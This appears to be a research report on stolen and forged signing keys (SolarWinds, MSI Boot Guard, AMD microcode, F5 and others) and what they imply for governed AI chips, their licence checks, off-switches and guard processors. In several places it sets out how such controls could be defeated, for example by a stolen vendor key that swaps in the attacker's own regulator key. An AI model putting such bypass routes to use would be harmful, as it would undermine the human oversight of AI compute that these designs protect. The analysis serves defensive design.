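The Board could not establish how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, among them an insider who had copied the key at its creation and a quantum computer that could break the mathematics. Nine months later it was still investigating. In September 2023 the company had said the most probable explanation was that the group had found the key during an intrusion in 2021, in a crash dump, which is a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of the key in any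 such file, but it corrected the statement only in March 2024.

The group did break into Microsoft's network in 2021, through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought, and looked for documents about identity systems. But no direct evidence connects this intrusion with the stolen key, and the Board left open whether the group had taken other keys.

Revocation worked much better here than against Stuxnet, because Microsoft ran the servers that checked the tokens and could make them all reject the key. Storm-0558 turned to phishing almost immediately, which suggests that it had lost its access. Revoking the key also helped investigators, because Microsoft no longer signed anything with it, so any further use had to come from the intruders. A vendor whose chips are in other people's buildings has no central way to make them all reject a stolen key.

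### SolarWinds

The intruders who attacked SolarWinds, an American software company, didn't need a copy of its signing key. The company sold Orion, a program that businesses and government agencies use to manage their networks. A build server turns the source code that programmers write into a finished product, which the vendor then signs. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that worked on the investigation, reports that the intruders put a tool called Sunspot on the build server.

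Every second, Sunspot checked whether the server was compiling Orion. If it was, according to SecurityWeek, the tool replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original. Programmers who checked the source code in its usual place would have seen no change. The intruders had tested the method first. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that SolarWinds unknowingly sent customers an update containing the trial changes in October 2019, and that by February 2020 the intruders were inserting the real back door, which SolarWinds signed and distributed through its normal updates.

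As many as 18,000 customers received the altered program, but the intruders sent further malware to only a few hundred of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Malware Implant Discovered as Part of SolarWinds Attack* calls the attackers Russian, though it notes that CrowdStrike did not attribute the attack to anyone. In April 2021 the US government formally attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied involvement.

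Keeping the key in a hardware security module would not have stopped SolarWinds from signing the altered software, because the signing request came from the right server and was for a genuine release. SolarWinds later revoked its certificate so that computers would stop trusting the altered versions, and re-signed its clean software with a new one.

When attackers trick a vendor into signing altered software, the vendor is left with evidence. SolarWinds had sent out every altered release itself, so investigators could examine and date each one. When an attacker signs with a copied key on his own computer, the vendor has no record, and no one else learns of the signature unless a victim finds it. One proposed remedy is to record signatures in public logs.

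### Compelled signing

A government with legal authority over a vendor can try to compel it to sign software. In February 2016 a US court, at the FBI's request, ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI needed Apple because the phone would run only software signed by Apple. Apple refused. In a later filing, government lawyers wrote that they could have asked for the source code and the signing key instead, but thought Apple would find that even less acceptable. The FBI dropped the case in March after an outside party found another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on the order.

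The FBI's request was narrow, since Apple could have tied the software to that one phone, but a copy of the signing key would have given the government power over every iPhone. Courts have sometimes demanded a company's private key. In 2013 the owner of Lavabit, an email service that Edward Snowden had used, shut it down after a US court ordered him to hand over the key that protected all his customers' connections. That key encrypted web traffic and did not sign software, but the order shows that a court may be willing to demand a key that protects many people to investigate one of them.

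There is no publicly known case of a government secretly forcing a chip vendor to sign altered firmware. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such an order could forbid the vendor to talk about it, and outsiders would see only a normal release with a valid signature.

### NVIDIA's expired certificates

Criminals steal signing keys too, and sometimes publish them, which makes the consequences easier to study. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and began to release stolen files, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because Microsoft had made an exception for older certificates to keep older hardware working. Within days researchers found common hacking tools signed with the stolen keys.

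The leaked keys could sign drivers and other programs for Windows, but not firmware for NVIDIA's graphics chips. The chips check firmware against different keys, and no public evidence suggests that Lapsus$ obtained those. Because a large vendor has many signing keys, it is hard to judge how serious a theft is without knowing which devices accept the stolen keys and for what purposes.

Lapsus$ also demanded that NVIDIA remove a limit from some of its gaming cards. In 2021 the company had begun to sell cards that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping that miners would leave them to gamers. NVIDIA had said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit. But within weeks of the first such card's release, the company accidentally published a signed test driver that switched the limit off on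 some computers.

### MSI and the Boot Guard keys

A more serious leak followed in 2023 at MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and circuit boards. A group called Money Message broke in, demanded $4 million and published the stolen files when MSI did not pay, according to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. The security firm Binarly found private keys for signing the firmware of 57 products, and keys for Boot Guard, an Intel technology that checks a computer's start-up firmware. Binarly (2023) later counted 166 products with affected Boot Guard keys, but the Help Net Security article and Duo's *Intel BootGuard, Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak* both give 116.

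Under Boot Guard, the computer's manufacturer creates a key pair and burns a fingerprint of the public key into fuses in the Intel hardware. The machine then checks the first part of its firmware against that key at every start. Someone with only the ordinary firmware keys could produce an update that looked like MSI's. Duo considered the combination potentially far worse because the altered firmware would also pass the hardware's check if that person had the Boot Guard keys too.

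Intel pointed out that the manufacturer generates these keys and that they are not Intel's own signing keys, according to Tom's Hardware's *Boot Guard Keys From MSI Hack Posted, Endangering PCs* (2023). Intel's design was therefore not broken, but its protection of each computer depended on MSI keeping the key secret. The damage may also extend beyond MSI. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* reports that several vendors had used the same Boot Guard keys, although each should have made its own, and that Binarly was still finding leaked keys on its customers' devices. Another manufacturer, Supermicro, said that its products did not appear to be affected, according to PC Gamer's *Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*.

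After the breach, MSI advised customers to download firmware only from its official website. This helps people who want genuine firmware, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants to run other firmware. A manufacturer can also leak a signing key without being hacked. In 2025 researchers found what appeared to be private Boot Guard keys from Clevo, another Taiwanese manufacturer, in a firmware update package alongside user manuals and internal tools.

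### Why a fixed key is hard to replace

MSI could make new keys for its next products, but it could not put them into the machines it had already sold, because a fuse can change only once. Some chips instead keep the public key in read-only memory, whose contents are part of the circuit. Designers make the key permanent on purpose, because if software could replace it, an attacker could substitute his own key without stealing the vendor's. But this also prevents the vendor from replacing the key after a theft.

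The usual compromise is to give the device spare keys, as on NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, so that the vendor can revoke a stolen one. This helps only if the vendor has stored the spare private keys somewhere the thief did not reach. The device also has to verify that the order to revoke comes from the vendor. If the stolen key is enough to authorise such an order, the thief can try to revoke the vendor's remaining keys first.

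The order must then reach the device. A machine without a network connection may never receive it, and an owner who benefits from the stolen key has a reason to block it. Revocation also makes the device reject all the old firmware that the vendor signed with the same key, so the device won't start unless new firmware is installed first. Vendors can reduce the problem by using the fixed key only to approve other signing keys, which they can replace more easily, but this is secure only if the fixed key stays secret for the life of the hardware.

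Sony was in this position with the PlayStation 3, and its attackers were customers. In December 2010 a group of hackers who wanted to run their own software on the console showed that Sony had reused a supposedly random number when signing, which let them calculate its private keys. Another hacker soon published a key from near the root of the chain of trust. Sony changed the keys it could and altered later models, but it never fully fixed the consoles it had already sold.

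### AMD's faulty signature check

An attacker may not need the private key if the signature check is faulty. Processors contain microcode, a layer of internal instructions that the maker can patch to correct errors, and AMD's processors are supposed to accept only patches that AMD has signed. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that they could make patches that its Zen processors accepted as genuine. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their account.

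To check a patch, the processor reduces both AMD's public key and the patch to short fingerprints. This is safe only if nobody can make a different key or patch with the same fingerprint. AMD chose a function that does not prevent this if the attacker knows a certain secret value, which every Zen processor has to contain. The researchers pointed out that exposing the value in one chip would therefore compromise every other chip that shares it. The result was a class break, even though AMD's private signing key stayed safe.

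According to AMD, an attacker needs administrator rights on the computer to exploit the flaw. Those rights are hard for an outsider to get, but the flaw mainly threatened confidential computing, in which the processor protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. That company already has administrator rights, and the owner of a governed AI chip would have them too.

AMD could repair the flaw because it could change the check. Its fix, which it sent to computer makers on 17 December 2024, switches the check to a sound function before the main processor cores can load a patch. In January 2025 the manufacturer ASUS accidentally revealed the fix by mentioning it on a download page. Google and AMD announced the flaw on 3 February, 131 days after Google first reported it. In April AMD added Zen 5, its newest generation, to the list of affected processors.

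The repair was still incomplete more than a year later. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), guidance from the makers of a Linux operating system, explains that owners need new start-up firmware from their computer's manufacturer. Without it, the processor can't check the new type of signature, and the last microcode it can load dates from October 2025. The fix therefore depends on every manufacturer issuing an update and every owner installing it. AMD does let customers check remotely, through attestation, that a server has the fix.

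An intelligence agency has probably forged signatures by a related method. Flame, a spying program that researchers found in the Middle East in 2012, used a forged Microsoft certificate to pose as a Windows update. Its makers forged the certificate by exploiting MD5, an outdated fingerprint function, with a technique new to academic cryptographers. The Washington Post attributed Flame to the United States and Israel. Flame is a rare known exception to Shamir's law, because its makers penetrated the cryptography.

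### F5 replaces its keys

F5 is an American company whose BIG-IP products direct and filter traffic to other companies' servers. The Stack's *F5 admits major sustained breach. Source code, undisclosed vulns. stolen* (2025) reported that F5 announced on 15 October 2025 that an attacker had had "long-term, persistent access" to its systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive the same day. According to the passage of the directive in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), an actor affiliated with a state, which the passage does not name, had taken part of the BIG-IP source code and information about vulnerabilities.

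F5 had known about the intrusion since August, and the Justice Department had let it delay the announcement on national security grounds. On 13 October, two days before going public, F5 replaced its signing certificates and keys. The Stack quotes Ryan Dewhurst of the security firm watchTowr, who said the replacement was not a routine update and that F5 had not ruled out the theft of the old keys. He said that if someone had stolen them, malicious updates could be "indistinguishable from the real thing."

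F5's assurances don't rule out that the intruders copied a signing key. In its stock market filing, the company said that it had no evidence of changes to its source code or its build and release systems, and CyberScoop reported that outside reviewers had found none either. The security chief repeated this a week later in F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), without mentioning the change of keys. This is evidence against the intruders having tricked F5 into signing malicious code, as happened at SolarWinds. But someone who had copied a key could sign code on his own computer without changing anything at F5. F5 may have replaced its keys as a precaution, and no public evidence shows that the intruders used a stolen key.

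State hackers also broke into the firewall maker SonicWall in 2025. The company said the hackers took backup copies of customers' settings but did not reach its source code or firmware. Customers therefore had to change the passwords and other secrets in their firewalls, but could still trust SonicWall's signature.

F5's customers had a more awkward job, because older BIG-IP systems did not recognise the new keys. Systems that checked signatures therefore refused to install the releases that F5 was urging customers to adopt. The workaround in F5's *Bug ID 2083217* (2025) was to switch off signature checking, install the new release and switch checking on again. Going back to an older release required the same steps. F5 strongly recommended checking each file by hand with a separate procedure. F5's *Bug ID 2130349* (2025) describes the opposite problem on one platform, where updated systems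 refused software from before the change. F5 opened the first record on 30 September, 13 days before it replaced the keys, so it had prepared the change in advance.

Many customers managed the update, and F5 counted 24,000 downloads of the new releases within about a week. They could update because their systems let an administrator turn the check off. A governed AI chip couldn't safely offer that option, since its owner could use it to install firmware without the limits.

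## Do states usually go around the chip?

In the best-documented operations against secure devices, agencies worked in warehouses, boardrooms and company networks and left the chips alone. It is tempting to conclude that states usually go around chip protections, and that better protections would hardly trouble them. The argument runs like this:

1. A system is only as strong as the cheapest way of defeating it.
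2. For a state, the routes that avoid the chip are often cheaper than attacking it.
3. States have taken those routes.
4. So hardening the chip alone does little against states.

### The cheapest route

A proposed off-switch for AI chips shows why the easiest route matters. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the chip. Each block stops a simple but essential operation unless the block has recently received a valid licence. An attacker with laboratory tools would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

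The reversal holds only for someone who attacks the blocks. In the main design, each block accepts any licence with a valid signature from the authoriser, such as a regulator. Petrie acknowledges that a thief with the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences and "completely bypass" the off-switch. Having ten thousand blocks instead of one would add no protection against that thief. Thiergart and colleagues similarly warn that an attacker who can modify the chip during manufacturing can install a back door that gets past every other protection.

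But the routes around the chip give an attacker different capabilities, so one can't always replace another. Stolen SIM keys decrypt phone calls but don't unlock a phone. An implant in a router gives an agency access to one network. The key that signs router firmware is of little use until the agency can deliver firmware to the router. If an agency already holds one locked device and wants its contents, attacking the chip may be the most direct way in.

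The cheapest route also differs from one state to another. The vendor's own government may be able to get a court order, and a country that the chips pass through can open the parcels. A state with neither advantage has to break into the vendor's network or attack the chip. Breaking into the network is a hostile act that the vendor may notice, whereas the state can buy chips and attack them in its own laboratory, where nobody else is likely to find out. An attacker who cares about secrecy may therefore do better to attack the chip, even if that costs more.

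### Whether the chip is the expensive route

Ansari (2026) sets out the second premise clearly in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules will mostly look for weak firmware or flaws in the licence check. Well-funded non-state groups can carry out some physical attacks. States can edit a chip's circuits or reverse-engineer the whole design, but Ansari thinks that attacking thousands of chips one by one makes no economic sense even for them. Ansari thinks the greater danger from states is a back door added during design, packaging or fabrication, because it would be in every chip of the production run.

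This is an engineer's judgement, and Ansari gives no cost figures for either kind of attack. But it is plausible, because circuit editing is slow and a mistake can ruin the chip. Petrie adds that the most common editing tools cannot resolve the features of the most advanced chips. States already employ hackers, customs officers and lawyers for other purposes, so one more intrusion may cost them little extra.

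The judgement assumes that the chip is hard to break, and many chips have not been. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of ways to check whether states are keeping to AI rules, calls the history of hardware security features mixed at best. It gives the example of a graduate student with a laptop who in 2020 broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. It also cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies of Intel and AMD. One expert told its researchers that the security community had broken every hardware security module it had got hold of. Vendors use such modules to guard signing keys, so this weakness also matters for the routes around the chip.

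In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix announced that they had extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, using physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. With such keys, they could make it look as though NVIDIA's confidential computing was protecting a workload when it wasn't.

There is less evidence on the other side. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. The iPhone is an encouraging exception. In the early 2010s, owners could often get around its secure boot with publicly available tools, but according to a passage quoted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the public methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated in several years.

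Most of these breaks came from academics and hobbyists, who publish what they find and have far less money than a state. If they can defeat a chip cheaply, so can a state, which then doesn't need to bribe anyone or break into an office. The second premise is therefore strongest for well-designed chips in large numbers. If a chip has a serious flaw, attacking it directly may be the cheapest option.

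### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how the number of chips affects the choice.

Suppose a state wants to unlock *n* chips that it owns. It can attack them physically, which costs $5 million for the laboratory and the research, plus $2,000 for each chip:

cost of physical attack = $5,000,000 + $2,000 × *n*

Or it can try to steal the key that signs the licences. Each attempt costs $50 million and succeeds half the time, so the state needs two attempts on average:

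average cost of key theft = $50,000,000 ÷ ½ = $100,000,000

The key works on every chip, so the $95 million cost of getting it doesn't depend on *n*. Physical attacks cost $2,000 × *n*, which reaches $95 million at 47,500 chips. With more chips than that, going after the key costs the state less than attacking them physically.

If the designers harden the chip so that the physical attack costs ten times as much, or $20,000 per chip, the crossover falls to 4,750 chips. The table shows how this affects attackers of different sizes.

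| Chips to unlock | Physical attack before hardening | Physical attack after hardening | Key theft | Cheapest route, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $7 million | $25 million | $100 million | $7 million, then $25 million |
| 10,000 | $25 million | $205 million | $100 million | $25 million, then $100 million |
| 100,000 | $205 million | $2,005 million | $100 million | $100 million both times |

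The attacker with 10,000 chips now steals the key instead of opening the chips, and pays four times as much as before. The attacker with 100,000 chips pays the same as before, because it was already going to steal the key. This is the strongest argument that hardening the chip does little against states, because states are the attackers most likely to have that many chips.

But hardening still matters against smaller attackers. Petrie's design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret non-state project with about $1 billion. In the example, hardening helps most at about 10,000 chips.

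Hardening the chip also keeps the vendor's other defences from going to waste. Suppose the vendor leaves the chip unchanged and spends its money on guarding the key, until only one theft attempt in eight succeeds. Stealing the key then costs $400 million on average, but the attacker with 100,000 chips can open them for $205 million instead. Further spending on the key doesn't raise this attacker's costs unless the chip improves too.

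The result also depends heavily on what an attacker learns from the first chip. The example assumes the state has to repeat the work on every chip. If all the chips contain the same secret, and that secret is enough to unlock them, the state can extract it once for about $5 million and never needs to steal the key, however many chips it has. AMD's processors had a similar weakness, since a value exposed in one processor helped an attacker forge patches for the others. Petrie's main design avoids this weakness by storing only a public key on the chip, so there is no secret to extract.

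Designers can also reduce what an attacker gets for its money. O'Gara and colleagues point out that AI accelerators last about three years and that a new generation arrives about every two, so an attack soon loses its value. They add that if chip designs vary widely, a method that defeats one design works on only a fraction of all chips. In the example, the state would then have to pay the $5 million again for each design. Splitting the chips between several licence keys would likewise limit what a thief gained from one theft, as long as the keys were not all stored in one place.

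The $100 million is only an average, and the cost of real operations would vary widely. One attacker in sixteen would fail four times in a row and spend $200 million without getting the key. One attempt can also make the next harder, because a vendor that notices it may move the key somewhere safer. And a state may care more about being caught than about the money.

### What the known cases can show

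States have gone around the chip. They have altered typewriters and routers on their way to customers, owned a cipher company for decades and stolen signing keys. Outsiders can't tell whether states usually do this, because nobody outside the agencies knows how many operations of each kind there have been, including the secret ones.

The public knows about these operations because somebody leaked documents, a victim found something or a plan went wrong. Some kinds of operation are much more likely to be exposed this way than others. Subverting a vendor involves managers, engineers and customers, any of whom may talk. Interdiction leaves an object in the victim's building. When an agency studies a chip in its own laboratory, no victim is there to notice, and if it later uses what it learned, the victim may never work out how the agency got in.

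The count could be very misleading if one kind of operation is exposed more often than the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agencies have carried out 100 operations around the chip and 100 against it. If one in ten of the first kind becomes public but only one in a hundred of the second, the public will know of ten around the chip and one against it. People would conclude that agencies go around the chip ten times as often, when they do both equally often.

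Known cases probably undercount key thefts as well as attacks on chips, because a copied key also leaves little trace. Gemalto's first check for a breach found nothing, according to The Next Web (2015), although within a week the company accepted that an operation had probably taken place. In *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys*, Schneier called the odds that the agencies had attacked only this firm "extraordinarily low". That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't identify another victim. There is no way to tell whether known cases undercount key thefts or chip attacks more.

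The public record also depends on whose secrets leaked. Much of what is public about interdiction and the theft of SIM keys comes from the documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA. Most of those documents describe the NSA and its closest partners around 2010, and these agencies mainly intercept communications. No comparable collection exists for the Chinese or Russian services, so the known cases are weak evidence of what those services prefer.

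### Research on Apple's chips

The same leak contains evidence that agencies do attack chips themselves. In March 2015 The Intercept published documents about the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, a secret annual conference that the CIA had sponsored since 2006. In 2011 researchers from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, gave two talks there on extracting a key from Apple's A4 processor, which ran the iPhone 4 and the first iPad.

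Apple built two keys into the A4 processor. The User ID, which protected the owner's data, was different in every device, and Apple kept no copy of it. The Group ID, or GID, which encrypted the system software, was the same in every A4 device. The researchers wanted the GID. Extracting it from one phone would have given them the key for every A4 device, so the objection that physical attacks don't scale did not apply.

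The abstract for one talk, *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor*, describes how researchers had studied the processor's electromagnetic emissions during encryption to try to get the key out without damaging the chip. The abstract for the other, *Secure key extraction by physical de-processing of Apple's A4 processor*, describes taking the chip apart, though the presenters were still working out where on it Apple had stored the key. Both abstracts report progress and describe what the key would allow "if successful". The Intercept found nothing in the documents to show whether either method worked, or whether anyone had used the results in an operation. The CIA declined to comment.

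Even if the attack had succeeded, it would not have given the agencies full control of the phones. The GID encrypts software but does not sign it, and The Intercept corrected an early version of its story that suggested otherwise. *Why It's So Hard for the CIA to Hack Your iPhone*, from Tom's Guide, explains that an attacker with the GID would still need Apple's signing key to install false firmware. The GID would have let the agencies decrypt the start-up code and look for flaws in it. The researchers were attacking the chip to find a way around its signature check, so the case is hard to count for or against the claim that states usually go around the chip.

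The researchers had turned to the chip because Apple kept blocking easier methods. According to both abstracts, the intelligence agencies depended on "a very small number of security flaws" in Apple's software, many of them public, and Apple eventually fixed them. At the time, an outsider could read the start-up code only by exploiting one of those flaws. With the GID, the agencies could have examined the code whenever they liked.

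In another talk at the conference, in 2010, researchers claimed they could extract the keys used by BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, which relies on a security chip in the computer. If they were right, they had successfully attacked a chip, but no document describes anyone using the attack. In a 2012 talk, a Sandia presenter described a doctored version of Xcode, the program developers use to write iPhone apps. It could add a back door to every app a developer built with it, without attacking any chip. The Intercept noted that it was unclear how the agencies would get developers to use it.

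The available spending figures don't show which approach the agencies preferred. The leaked US intelligence budget includes a project to defeat commercial security products that had $35 million and more than 200 staff in 2012. It was due to develop new capabilities against 50 products by the end of 2013. Its aims covered network protocols, passwords and key management, but the published passages don't show how much of the money was for studying chips. The agencies evidently thought several routes were worth funding at once.

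### Whether strong chips change the route

An agency may go around a chip because the chip is strong, so a bypass does not show that the chip's protection is useless. The agencies that copied SIM keys from emails found the emails easier to get at than the cards. If card makers had responded by dropping the protection on the cards, they would have given the agencies a second easy route, one that ordinary criminals could also use.

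Defences can also change an agency's plans. GCHQ analysts suspected that encryption was protecting the SIM suppliers' messages, so they suggested looking into equipment makers and phone operators as targets instead. Apple's quick repairs had similarly pushed the Sandia researchers from software towards silicon. In both cases, a better defence redirected the attack but also made more work for the attacker.

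An attacker may sometimes have no convenient way around the chip. GCHQ's trials yielded almost nothing from two Pakistani networks, possibly because the networks had started to transfer keys more securely. If so, an ordinary precaution stopped a method that worked well elsewhere. But GCHQ already had keys for both networks from other sources. Securing transfers doesn't protect keys that have already been stolen, and it protects new keys only if the agency can't get them from its other sources.

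A defender can therefore gain from hardening a chip even if every attacker then switches to another route. The gain is how much more that route costs the attacker than breaking the unhardened chip would have. This may be a lot or, as with the owner of 100,000 chips in the invented example, nothing.

We can judge from the evidence whether states can go around the chip and when they have reason to, but not how often they do. Several states have defeated secure devices without breaking the chips inside them, and some of these operations exposed far more devices than any publicly known state attack on silicon. If one stolen key or one corrupted design opens every device, a state that wants to open many of them has a strong reason to steal the key or corrupt the design, and hardening the chip will not prevent this.

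## Which keys a governed AI chip depends on

Published designs for governed AI chips use five main kinds of key, which several organisations would hold. Some of these keys would let a state that stole them unlock every chip of a type, while others would only let it send false reports about one chip.

### Five kinds of key and who holds them

| Key | Who holds it | What it authorises | What a thief could do |
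|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | The chip's vendor | The code that every chip of the type will run | Sign firmware that leaves out the limits |
| Certificate key | The vendor, often with a lower-level key at the factory | The claim that a device key belongs to a genuine chip | Certify devices that the vendor never made |
| Licence key | A regulator or other licence provider | A set amount of computing on a particular chip | Issue as many licences as he likes |
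| Server key | Whoever runs the location or verification servers | The statement that a chip is in a permitted place or has passed a check | Sign false statements |
| Device key | The individual chip | That chip's reports about itself | Impersonate the chip |

How well a holder can protect a key also depends on how often the holder needs it. A vendor releases new firmware perhaps a few times a year and can lock the signing key away between releases. A factory uses its certificate key whenever it finishes a chip. A regulator would need its licence key all the time. If 100,000 chips each needed a new licence every week, the regulator would have to sign about ten a minute.

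The embedded off-switch requires far more signatures, because each of its security blocks needs its own licence. In one calculation, Petrie assumes that a chip has 1,000 blocks and that each receives two licences a day, which comes to about 2,300 signatures a second for 100,000 chips. The regulator would have to keep the signing key in machines that answer outside requests around the clock. RSA had a similar problem with the SecurID seeds, which it kept on a connected server to fill orders.

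The designs give the least detail about server keys. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could check chips' locations by measuring signal delays, for less than $1 million over several years. The servers would have to report their measurements to the regulator, and would presumably sign them. In a stricter version, the chip stops working if it cannot confirm its location. It then needs to store the servers' public keys to recognise the genuine ones.

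*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips disable themselves if someone moves them without permission or tampers with them, or if their licence expires. It claims only that this would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, and would not replace export controls. A state that bought its chips legally and now wants to use them without limits is a harder problem.

### Licences that the firmware checks

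*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes in detail how new firmware could make existing chips check licences. Each licence allows a certain number of clock cycles, the steps in which a processor works. In the paper's example, a licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week.

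After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence that passes four checks:

1. The licence names this chip.
2. Its serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used.
3. The number of cycles makes sense (it can't be negative, for example).
4. The signature matches the regulator's public key.

If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number and starts counting down the cycles. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

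The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the vendor's signature protects from changes. Someone who has the vendor's signing key can therefore leave the licence check in place, replace the regulator's public key with his own and issue himself licences, much as the intruder at Juniper replaced a constant. A regulator could lose control because of a theft from the vendor, even if it guarded its own key perfectly.

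Petrie thinks that chip makers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they have conflicting interests, such as avoiding the bad publicity of refusing one. A separate regulator would take over those decisions, but the chip maker would keep the more powerful key, which signs firmware. Petrie warns that an attacker could steal this key or get an employee to sign a modified version of the firmware. The chip maker could also mistakenly release firmware with a flaw in the licence check. A chip that last updated before that release could then install the flawed version and keep it indefinitely.

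The chip also needs memory that its owner cannot rewrite, or the owner could erase the record of used licences and use one again. Spare fuses could provide this memory, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If it had 100 and each licence used up one, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Longer licences are less work for the regulator, but they let the chip run for longer after the regulator decides to stop it.

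### Off-switches in the circuit

With the embedded off-switch, the licence check does not depend on the vendor's firmware key. Each security block checks licences without relying on anything outside it, so new firmware cannot change which licences the block accepts. The block produces a random number, and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number.

The chip's designers would build the regulator's public key into the wiring of each block. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into fuses after manufacture, when someone could write the wrong one by accident or on purpose. But nobody can change the wired-in key in a finished chip, so if a thief copies the matching private key, the blocks will accept licences signed with it for as long as the chip works.

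The paper suggests using different licence keys for different batches, to limit the damage from one theft. This may be hard if the key is in the wiring, since the factory would presumably need a slightly different mask (the stencil from which it prints the circuit) for each batch.

An attacker could also destroy the licence key instead of copying it. Destroying every copy would permanently disable all the chips, including those whose owners had followed the rules. A spy who uses a stolen key to read messages has no reason to destroy it, but a state might destroy the licence key to cripple a rival's data centres. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup makes the key harder to destroy but also gives attackers another copy to steal.

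The paper proposes adding some blocks that use other methods, in case someone breaks the public-key method, perhaps with a quantum computer. One type shares a secret 256-bit key with the regulator. The regulator then has to keep a copy of every one of these keys, which is the same weakness SIM cards have.

Another type uses no cryptography. The factory gives the block 10,000 random bits, and the regulator keeps a copy. For each licence, the block asks for 50 of these bits, which only someone with the copy should know. A thief who stole the regulator's copy could supply them all. Someone who had only recorded 100 licences would have seen at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. He would know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25, which gives 2²⁵ possibilities. Trying them all at one guess a second would take about a year.

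If some blocks in a chip depend on the regulator's private key and others on shared secrets, a thief would need both the key and the regulator's lists of secrets to satisfy every block. This makes theft harder only if the regulator keeps the key and the lists in different places.

### Guard processors and shared control

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a guard processor beside the accelerator in a sealed enclosure. The guard processor monitors the data going in and out. It uses the device key to sign reports about the accelerator's work, and it can also enforce rules. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its key, so the intruder should not be able to sign false reports with it.

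Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. Petrie and Aarne explain how a group could control updates. The guard processor has a list of approved signers and installs new firmware only if enough of them have signed it, so a thief who copies only one signer's key can't change the rules.

An update can also change the list itself, which lets the signers replace a stolen key. But a thief with enough keys could remove the rightful signers from the list and keep control of every device that installed his update.

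The signers may also have trouble showing that they haven't been careless or dishonest. They can easily prove that they signed an update by producing the signature, but according to Petrie and Aarne, proving that they did not sign one would probably require evidence from every device that holds the private key. If an unexplained update turned up with valid signatures, the other parties might not be able to tell whether someone had stolen the keys or the signers had secretly decided to sign it.

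Each licence could state the oldest firmware version that may still run, to stop owners from ignoring updates. A chip with older firmware would have to update before it could use the licence. If licences lasted three months, an owner could put off an update for up to three months. This method works only while the regulator controls the licence key, because someone who stole the key could write licences that allow the old version.

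This design relies less on the vendor's certificate key. When guard processors communicate, they can look up each other's public keys in a table, which the manufacturer would normally supply. For an agreement between states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors the manufacturing should publish its own table, so outsiders can compare them. If a thief used a stolen certificate key to certify a fake device, that device would be missing from the other tables.

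The guard processors also create temporary keys to encrypt the traffic between accelerators in a cluster. Each processor gives its key to every device that receives its data. Someone who breaks into one device could use the keys it has received to read the senders' traffic or forge messages from them. The breach would affect only devices that communicate with the compromised one.

### The SL5 draft and the feasibility taxonomy

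The SL5 standard, which is meant to protect AI companies from spies rather than control what they do with their chips, depends on the same vendor key. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, even if an attacker fully controls the server around them. They explain that the firmware implements all the other protections, so an attacker who can change it can switch off memory isolation, encryption and attestation.

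The draft also requires companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, and one of the tests is whether they reject unsigned code. This test would expose a broken signature check but not a stolen key, since an accelerator that rejects unsigned code can still run code signed with the stolen key.

Each accelerator also needs an identity key from the factory. The draft calls this key "unforgeable", but that is true only if the factory kept no copy and nobody else can use the certificate key. The draft also requires programs that run on the accelerator to be signed. If the company holds the signing key, this requirement stops outsiders from running their own code but does not protect a regulator from the company.

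Ansari ranks supply-chain back doors above physical attacks by states. Stolen signing keys belong in the same category as the back doors, although Ansari does not mention them in that passage. A state with the firmware key could reach every chip of a type without altering any hardware.

This weakens Ansari's proposed standard of protection. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. This is a reasonable standard for physical attacks. Suppose a state has altered 10,000 of its 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 50 at random. If they can recognise an altered chip, the chance that they pick only untouched ones is

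0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

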